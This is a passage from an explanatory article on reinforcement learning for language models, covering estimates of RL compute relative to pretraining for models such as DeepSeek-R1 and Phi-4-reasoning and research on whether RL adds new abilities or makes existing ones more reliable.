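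If a developer publishes the number of rollouts instead, outsiders can count tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion weights, went through 90 RL steps with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. Epoch AI assumes an average rollout of 10,000 tokens:

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens,

6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain the model. The average length is a rough estimate, read by eye from the midpoint of a graph in Microsoft's report. The factor of 6 operations per weight per token covers the updates but not generating the rollouts. Adding 2 for generation raises the total to about 5 × 10¹⁹, which is not an important difference.

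Nvidia's RL stage was nearly 4,000 times as large as Microsoft's, although both models did well on reasoning benchmarks. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning text from stronger models, Nvidia on text from DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Much of the RL that contributed to the two models therefore took place at DeepSeek and OpenAI, and neither estimate includes it. These small totals are also weak evidence of how much RL went into o1 or o3, which had no stronger reasoning model to imitate.

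### Why the figures for DeepSeek-R1 disagree

Published estimates put the RL behind R1 at about 20% of pretraining compute or at 3.75%. The higher figure comes from Ege Erdil, who made it soon after R1's release in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. He counted the tokens in the training loop of R1-Zero:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 rollouts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2 trillion tokens.

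Erdil counted 8 operations per token for each of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights. Four of these are for generation, twice the usual number, because V3's attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, needs an unusual amount of arithmetic at this length. The other four are for computing the update. Over all the tokens, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so RL used just under 20% as much compute as pretraining.

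Erdil could read the number of steps and the average length off DeepSeek's graphs, but the first version of the paper did not state how many questions and rollouts each step used. He took both numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation. They turned out to be far too high. Erdil's assumptions imply 524 million rollouts for the whole run, while the settings in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* give 5.3 million.

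The 3.75% figure, from Khatri and colleagues, is a ratio of GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining on the same type of chip, and 100,000 is 3.75% of that. The figure covers only R1-Zero. DeepSeek reports another 41,000 GPU-hours for training R1 itself and 5,000 for creating its SFT data, which brings the total to about 147,000, or 5.5% of pretraining.

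Repeating Erdil's calculation with the published settings gives a much lower share than either. At an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero's run used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. The true average was probably higher because rollouts became much longer late in the run, but even 10,000 tokens would give only 0.5%.

The shares of 3.75% and 0.2% to 0.5% are compatible if the chips were mostly idle. Together they imply that the run achieved only about 2% to 4% of the hardware's peak speed, which is below the range Epoch AI now assumes for RL. Waiting for the longest rollouts is a likely cause. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 steps, which took about 18 minutes at the run's average pace. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens a second. At that speed, one rollout of 32,768 tokens, the maximum length for most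 of the run, would take about 11 of those 18 minutes.

Erdil considered utilization this low but rejected it as unrealistic. This error partly offset the other one, so his cost estimate was much closer than his count of operations. He estimated that the GPU time for turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's hours come to about $0.3 million.

GPU-hours are the better measure of how much of DeepSeek's hardware RL took up, because a chip waiting for a long rollout cannot be used for pretraining. The smaller share, measured in FLOP, is the relevant one for comparisons with models whose compute is known only in FLOP. By either measure, R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from a run that was small compared with its pretraining.

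### Later disclosures by open developers

DeepSeek used little compute for post-training before R1. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, all post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported an RL budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. DeepSeek named insufficient post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models lagged behind closed ones on hard tasks. Performance had improved steadily as it increased the RL budget, and it expected further increases to bring more improvement.

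The 10% figure is ambiguous. The report's introduction applies it to post-training as a whole, while its evaluation section applies it to RL. The report does not specify whether "cost" means GPU-hours, FLOP or money. It is also unclear which pretraining the figure refers to, because V3.2 was developed from V3 through several rounds of further training. If the figure applies to RL and compares GPU-hours with the original pretraining of V3, RL took more than 266,000 GPU-hours, at least 2.6 times as many as for R1-Zero.

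Some of that was not RLVR in the strict sense, because DeepSeek had a language model score answers to general requests against criteria written for each prompt. The company also trained separate specialist models with RL in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their outputs as training data for the final model. An estimate based only on the last RL stage of V3.2 would leave out the compute used to train the specialists.

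RL's share of compute is even harder to determine for DeepSeek's next generation of models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the two models, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule this took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as for V3, so RL compute would have had to triple to keep its share. DeepSeek again trained specialists with SFT and GRPO, but it replaced the mixed RL stage that had completed V3.2 with on-policy distillation. In this method the model being trained writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. Like RL, this requires generating long answers, but no verifier scores them. The reported RL share could change considerably depending on whether this computation is counted as RL.

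The highest reported share is for a model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that its coding model Composer 1.5 had received more compute in RL than its base model had in pretraining, after a twentyfold increase in RL on the same base. This is a second-hand account on a commercial blog. Digital Applied also claims that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining compute at frontier developers in general, but one coding model is not enough evidence for that. The comparison for Composer 1.5 also depends on its base model, since RL compute more easily exceeds pretraining compute when the base is small and had little pretraining.

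The table puts these figures beside the earlier ones. The shares are comparable only where the unit is the same.

| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 times o1's, no absolute figure | not disclosed | OpenAI's chart, as read by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | a leap over Grok 3 similar to that from o1 to o3 | about equal on xAI's chart, no units | Khatri and colleagues for the leap; xAI for the share |
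| Phi-4-reasoning | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% (FLOP) | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's settings |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | under 1% (FLOP) | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, early estimate | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% (FLOP) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reported hours | about 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% (GPU-hours) | Khatri and colleagues |
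| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, recalculated | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2% to 0.5% (FLOP) | arithmetic from the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | given only as a share | over 10% (unit not stated) | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | RL on specialists, then distillation | – | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Composer 1.5 | 20 times as much as before on the same base | over 100% (second-hand) | Digital Applied |

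### Epoch AI's forecast of convergence

In May 2025 Epoch AI argued that RL compute could not keep growing as fast as it had between o1 and o3. The total compute of the largest training runs was then above 10²⁶ FLOP and growing about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of that total, so if it grew tenfold every few months it would reach the limit, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

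Suppose that RL runs started at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, Erdil's figure for R1, and the largest training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much. Allowing for growth in total training compute in the meantime, RL would catch up after 8 months if it grew tenfold every three months, after 11 months if it grew tenfold every four months, and after 15 months if it grew tenfold every five months.

Epoch AI thought that RL was probably not many orders of magnitude behind, because R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each received more than 10²³ FLOP of RL training. DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest that R1-Zero's run used closer to 10²² FLOP, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's may also have used less than 10²³ if hardware utilization was lower than assumed. Starting from 10²² and growing tenfold every four months, RL would not catch up for 20 months, until early 2027. But OpenAI had far more hardware than DeepSeek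 and may have used much more compute for o1 and o3, in which case the original forecast would stand.

Whether RL compute caught up with pretraining compute by mid-2026 depends on the developer. If xAI's chart is accurate, it had caught up there by July 2025, sooner than Epoch AI expected. At DeepSeek, RL's share rose from 3.75% for R1-Zero to over 10% for V3.2 in about eleven months. Even if V3.2's true share was two or three times the stated minimum, it was far from parity with pretraining, and the growth was much slower than tenfold every few months. Cursor's Composer 1.5 passed parity if the report about it is right, but Cursor's compute is not evidence about the largest runs.

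For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the evidence is mostly statements that RL compute was growing, not figures for how much. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January 2026 article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel wrote that the laboratories were intensely focused on scaling RL compute and that major capability gains were coming from it. This is consistent with the forecast, but it would be equally consistent with RL having risen from 1% to 20% of total compute.

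Compute may also have become a poorer measure of how much RL a model received. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling thin and says developers have probably made RL substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a run in 2026 could achieve more than o3's with the same number of operations, and a developer could get large gains from RL without raising RL's share of the compute budget. Epoch AI's earlier forecast had already noted that better data and algorithms, not compute, might have caused most of the progress up to then.

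An equal split of compute between pretraining and RL may not be the best one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on how to divide a fixed budget between the two. The researchers took versions of small models from different points in pretraining, spent the rest of the budget on RL, and compared the results. When the budget was small, nearly all of it was best spent on pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak starting model. As the budget grew, pretraining brought diminishing returns and the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. Large developers' models are thousands of times bigger, so the percentages may not carry over to them. If the pattern does, RL's share should rise as budgets grow, even without new discoveries about RL, and it could level off well below half.

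## 2025 to 2026: Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

How much a developer should spend on RL depends partly on what RL does to a model. If it can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, more RL could keep extending the model's abilities. If it only makes the model do reliably what it already did sometimes, the base model sets the limit, and raising that limit takes more pretraining. Researchers have argued about this since April 2025, mostly by comparing pass@k before and after RL.

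### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models, giving both the same number of attempts. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, along with versions of these that other researchers had already trained with GRPO on GSM8K and the MATH training problems. Yue and colleagues drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem on six problem sets, ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

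With one attempt, the RL versions did better. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every set. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Two RL models known for strong AIME scores started with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but also lost it as *k* rose. Results on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images followed the same pattern.

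The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the RL model's solutions. They measured the solutions' perplexity under the base model, which is higher the less probable the text is under that model. It was as low as the perplexity of the base model's own most typical answers. They conclude that all the RL model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. That is a broad conclusion to draw from this test, which covered two AIME problems with 16 answers each.

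They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

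After step 150, the model kept improving on the problems it trained on, but pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4. At step 150, coverage had fallen by less than a point. Yue and colleagues also tried five other RL algorithms in the same set-up. Three of the six algorithms finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on new problems, and all six did on MATH-500. The finding that RL fails to widen coverage is therefore better supported than the finding that RL narrows it. The narrowing seems to depend on how long the run lasts and how few problems it uses.

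### A case with two problems

The pass@k curves can cross even on a test with only two problems. Suppose the base model solves each problem with probability 0.02 per attempt. After RL training, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. The base model's pass@k is then 1 − 0.98ᵏ, and the RL model's is (1 − 0.1ᵏ)/2.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
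| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 128 | 92% | 50% |

The RL model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer. With 35 or more attempts, the base model does better because it will probably find each solution at least once. RL can make the model stop solving the second problem because the probabilities of its possible approaches must sum to one. If the two problems need different approaches, an update that favours the first approach makes the second less likely.

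No experiment can prove that the RL model in this example never solves the second problem. If it succeeded once in a thousand attempts on average, 128 attempts would all fail 88% of the time. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with an astronomical number of attempts any model would solve any problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. "New ability" can therefore only mean that the success rate has gone from negligible to useful at a practical number of attempts.

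### Longer training and more rollouts

One reply is that the runs were too short or explored too little. In the ProRL project, researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of RL steps. They penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and replaced that copy from time to time so that the model could keep changing. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, count ProRL among the better evidence that RL can broaden a model's abilities. They summarise ProRL as reporting solutions that sampling from the base model does not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest.

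ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the model from that point, with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. They reasoned that a small number of rollouts can miss correct approaches that the model rarely takes. An approach with a probability of 1% is missing from all 16 rollouts 85% of the time, but from all 512 only 0.6% of the time. When it is missing, the update can make it even rarer, because the successes that were sampled gain probability at its expense. In a simplified simulation with 10,000 correct choices out of 128,000, small groups of samples made some correct choices less likely, while very large groups did not.

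They ran both settings on 64 H100s:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym (logic and puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts per problem | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

So the training recipe caused at least part of the plateau. The larger groups also used computation more efficiently. 62% of samples were usable for training instead of 41%, and the same chips generated almost twice as many samples per second. But the gains were one or two points, and at equal compute the average advantage over the old setting was a third of a point. The scores are also pass@1, so they don't show whether the model now solves anything its base model could not. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase,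 from 8 rollouts to 32. Pass@128 improved a little, but the base model still scored higher.

Two other results are weaker replies than they look. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds the problems at the edge of what the model can solve and adds guidance from a teacher on only those. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation from a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve, so the extra coverage may well come from the teacher. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that RL versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights keep their lead as *k* grows, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-weight model shrinks. However, it tests only up to *k* = 16, and most of Yue's curves cross at a higher *k*.

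### Combining skills

Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL composes skills from pretraining into new ones, according to the summary in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each step right with probability 0.7, and one mistake ruins the result. The model will succeed about once in 55 million attempts. If RL raises the probability per step to 0.98, the model will succeed 36% of the time. On long tasks, then, RL can give a model an ability it effectively lacked by making each step more reliable.

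*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some experimental support for the idea that RL can chain together skills a model is already good at. The researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length, so that no model can have seen them before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training, did well on expressions with a few operations and worse as they grew longer. The researchers trained it with RL on 700 expressions of five operations, and separately on 700 of ten. An exact match with a long decimal is very rare, so they gave partial reward for answers close to the right value. The trained model's average score rose above the original's best of 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues think RL extended the model's skill at single operations to longer chains. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training, did not beat its own best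 of 16 from before training. Sixteen attempts is again a low bar, and arithmetic is a narrow task.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, and at least one becomes likely over many attempts. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time, without ever reasoning correctly, has a pass@256 of 92%. The base model could benefit more from this because its answers vary more.

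Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. For each model, they checked 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved in less than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its problems, and the RL model for 23. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the RL model for four out of six. These samples are small. The programming results are probably better evidence against the objection, since a program hardly ever passes a full set of tests by luck, and the curves cross there as well.

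Some researchers prefer a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which requires a valid chain of reasoning as well as a correct answer. Tu and colleagues note that it often shows larger gains from RL than plain pass@k does, though mainly where the training rewarded the reasoning itself. They also caution that the written chain may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A reasonable conclusion is that guessing shifts the point where the curves cross, in some tests by a lot, but does not cause the crossing.

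### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, so about three-quarters of that gain needed no information about correctness.

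The first published figures were lower for both random and correct rewards. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article by Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, gives 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. Rewarding only wrong answers gave 21.2, and rewarding any answer in the required box gave 19.8. Lambert had a small part in the study.

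A random reward should push each token's probability up as often as down, and so have no net effect. Lambert and his co-authors traced the effect it does have to clipping, which limits how far one batch may move a token's probability. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the upper limit applied, and no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore limit decreases in that token's probability but not increases, so the probability tends to drift upwards. A token at 0.5 doesn't drift this way, because it can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to write becomes more common.

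One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in the middle of a solution without running it. Solutions with code were more often correct, and their share rose from about 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. Llama and OLMo 2, a fully open model family, had no equally useful habit to strengthen, so they improved little or got worse.

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen's gains, which is that the model had already memorised many of the test answers. If so, training that strengthens its existing habits will bring those answers out. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to continue, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's figures dropped to 0% and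 2%. On the generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave small and unstable changes, and reversed rewards ruined its performance. Part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from format. The base model scored much better without the official chat template, and training with the template brought its score back to roughly that level.

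Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because some researchers have found gains on other models and calculate that the clipping effect is too small to act as a training signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices more concentrated. It also says that its training problems do not appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but Wu's evidence of contamination concerns the test problems.

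Newer work suggests that the effects of random-reward training depend on the starting model's existing behaviour and are not specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the string produced a very different outcome from training on the string alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way. Since neither the reward nor the string contained any mathematics, the instruction must have triggered behaviour the models already had.

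All this is strong evidence that a large gain on a benchmark can come entirely from what the model had learned before RL. The arithmetic experiment suggests that correct rewards can sometimes do more. The contamination also weakens part of the case that RL adds no new abilities. A base model that has memorised answers to MATH-500 or AIME 2024 will look as though it could solve those problems before RL, which inflates its pass@k in comparisons like Yue's. Yue's results on Llama and on newer programming problems are less likely to be affected.

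### How much of the gain is measurement

Even pass@1 gains are less certain than published tables suggest. Tu and colleagues re-tested several RL-trained models with one verifier, comparable prompts and the average of 32 single attempts:

| Model | Test | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
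| ProRL's 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| ProRL's 1.5B model | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |
| DAPO's 32B model | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

The differences run in both directions, and some arise because developers averaged over different numbers of attempts or used different settings. On an exam of 30 problems, the random seed and sampling settings alone can change a score by 3 to 5 points. Comparisons within one study, such as BroRL's, are more reliable than comparisons between studies, but a two-point gain on AIME from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

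Tu and colleagues also looked at factual questions, where a model may decline to answer. Qwen2.5-14B left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with RL left 103. On the questions that all the models of that size attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. A score that rewards attempts would have shown an improvement. A version trained by imitation, using distillation from R1, left 102 unanswered, so the effect comes from reasoning training in general. R1 itself did better. It left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, and was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%). Tu and colleagues want claims about reasoning to be treated as provisional until someone has repeated them with equal budgets and clean tests, but they do not regard RLVR as ineffective.

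### Chess as a controlled test

Nobody can list every solution an ordinary language model might produce and see what RL did to each, but the legal moves in a chess position are few enough to do this. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL to puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. For each position, it computed the probability of every legal move before and after RL, averaged over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

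On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already the most likely, while the correct one stayed outside the top three. Sharpening all the model's move probabilities by the same amount fitted the changes only moderately well.

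RL raised pass@1 throughout. Pass@16 stayed almost flat for the larger models and in some cases fell slightly, and spending the same compute on more pretraining could raise it more. The smallest of the four models, with 20 million weights, did improve on pass@16 early in training. The flat curves agree with Yue and colleagues, but RL also made some initially unlikely moves more probable, which gives some support to the view that it adds abilities. How new those moves were is debatable. A move with a probability of 4% will turn up in 16 attempts about half the time, so the model could already find it by the pass@16 standard. The pass@16 averages also leave out the hardest puzzles, because the models rarely solved any of them.

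After RL, the models considered more and better candidate moves, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. This is some evidence against the idea that RL readily chains skills into long sequences, at least in models of this size.

### Transfer and coverage in October 2026

The most detailed comparison so far uses larger models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem on tests from several fields.

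Qwen and Gemma both improved at mathematics. On many other tests, the same training data raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming scores but not all of its other scores. SFT on mathematics solutions did more harm outside mathematics, especially to Gemma, whose scores fell on every non-mathematics test.

In most cases, especially in mathematics, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but there were clear exceptions. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task on which the base model rarely succeeded, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on the same task rose even though its pass@1 fell. On a set of contest programming problems, Qwen's coverage moved in opposite directions after training on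 mathematics and after training that included code.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to describe the strategies in each Qwen model's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the RL model. But 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, whereas 11 of the RL model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen answers are too few to show that such a strategy is new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

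Their mathematical model explains both outcomes without assuming that RL adds new strategies. It treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training shifts the choice towards strategies that worked on related training problems. In the idealised limit, it eliminates the others and keeps the base model's relative proportions among those that remain. Suppose the base model uses strategy A in 60% of attempts, B in 30% and C in 10%, and training favours A and B equally. Afterwards it uses A in 67% and B in 33%. Success on a new problem that only B can solve rises from 30% to 33%, while success on one that only C can solve falls from 10% to zero. If training had favoured C instead, success on that last problem would have become reliable. A test can therefore show wider or narrower coverage depending on which strategies its problems need. The mathematical model rests on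 strong assumptions, but it fits the mixed results better than a general rule that RL either expands or narrows what a language model can do.

### Whether this holds for the largest models

All of these models are small beside the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sell, and most of the RL runs were short. The longest run Yue and colleagues did themselves produced about 460,000 rollouts on a 7-billion-weight model. R1-Zero's run produced 5.3 million much longer rollouts on a model with five times as many active weights. In the Interconnects article, Lambert accepts that academic results mostly show RL eliciting abilities a model already has, but argues that this isn't enough to explain o3. He finds it hard to see how anyone would have elicited o3's way of searching the web from an earlier model. He guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that post-training took 1% to 3% of o1's compute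 and 10% to 30% of o3's.

Lambert also quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who notes that RL taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human, and sees nothing in the algorithm that would stop it from giving language models new knowledge too. Yue and colleagues are less hopeful about the same comparison. They argue that a Go program can start from random play and still win some games, but a language model has so many possible texts to choose from that it must stay close to what pretraining taught it to find rewards, since most departures get no reward. They suggest that better exploration, larger runs and tasks with many rounds of interaction might change this. Large developers have since moved towards such tasks.

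A stronger base model should help, because it occasionally solves harder problems and so gives RL correct answers to reinforce. But more RL could also narrow coverage further, as it did between steps 150 and 450 of Yue's run. The small experiments cannot show which effect would be larger at a thousand times the compute. Outsiders also cannot repeat the comparison on a model like o3, because that requires sampling hundreds of answers from its base model, which OpenAI has not released.

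## October 2025 onwards: Is the gain from training or from longer thinking?

Two models can get the same number of attempts at a problem and still use different amounts of computation. R1-Zero's training curve mixed the effects of training and longer answers, and comparisons between models can do the same, because a reasoning model may write ten to thirty times as many tokens per answer as the model it came from. Whether the gain comes from training or from longer answers affects cost, because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference compute with every answer. A ChatGPT query without reasoning used to cost less than a cent, according to *RL for LLMs* (2026), lecture slides by Noam Brown of OpenAI.

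In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that most of the gains credited to RL came from longer answers, and that companies would not be able to keep increasing RL compute cheaply for much longer.

### What reasoning training was worth

Earlier that year, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated the value of reasoning training by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain and calculated it in three steps.

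1. Take the benchmark scores and training compute of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score for any amount of pretraining compute.
2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that amount by the training compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

The result was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its reasoning successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the models' training compute, so a tenfold gain would be very large relative to the compute added.

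The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model descends from. For example, o3 may descend from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was. Ho and Berg did not attempt the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, because they had too few data points and because DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from an early version of R1.

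Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, and an improvement of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Two tests with hardly any improvement were GeoBench, in which a model guesses the location of a photograph, and a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suggest that fiction is hard to score during training and that GeoBench depends partly on skill with images. They admit these explanations don't fit every case. Reasoning models did better on another test with images, and o1 beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative answers to open questions, although GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and probably had more training compute. Most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, so these results probably overstate how widely reasoning training helps in ordinary work.

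### How much came from longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with "extended thinking" on or off, so the tenfold gain can be roughly split between training and longer thinking. With extended thinking off, the model kept about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about 3.2. But even with extended thinking off, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the half that Epoch AI credited to training came from longer answers.

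In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord corrected for this with the same data. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote at different thinking budgets and drew a line through the points. He compared the older model's score with the line at the same number of tokens. The gap between them is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

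| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | At equal answer length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. On the mock AIME, the straight line exaggerates the gap between the gain from training and the gain from longer thinking, because scores are close to zero at the low end, where the true curve must flatten. Ord still found a much smaller gain from training when he used an S-shaped curve. He also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had improved the base model in between, the share of the gain due to RL would be even smaller.

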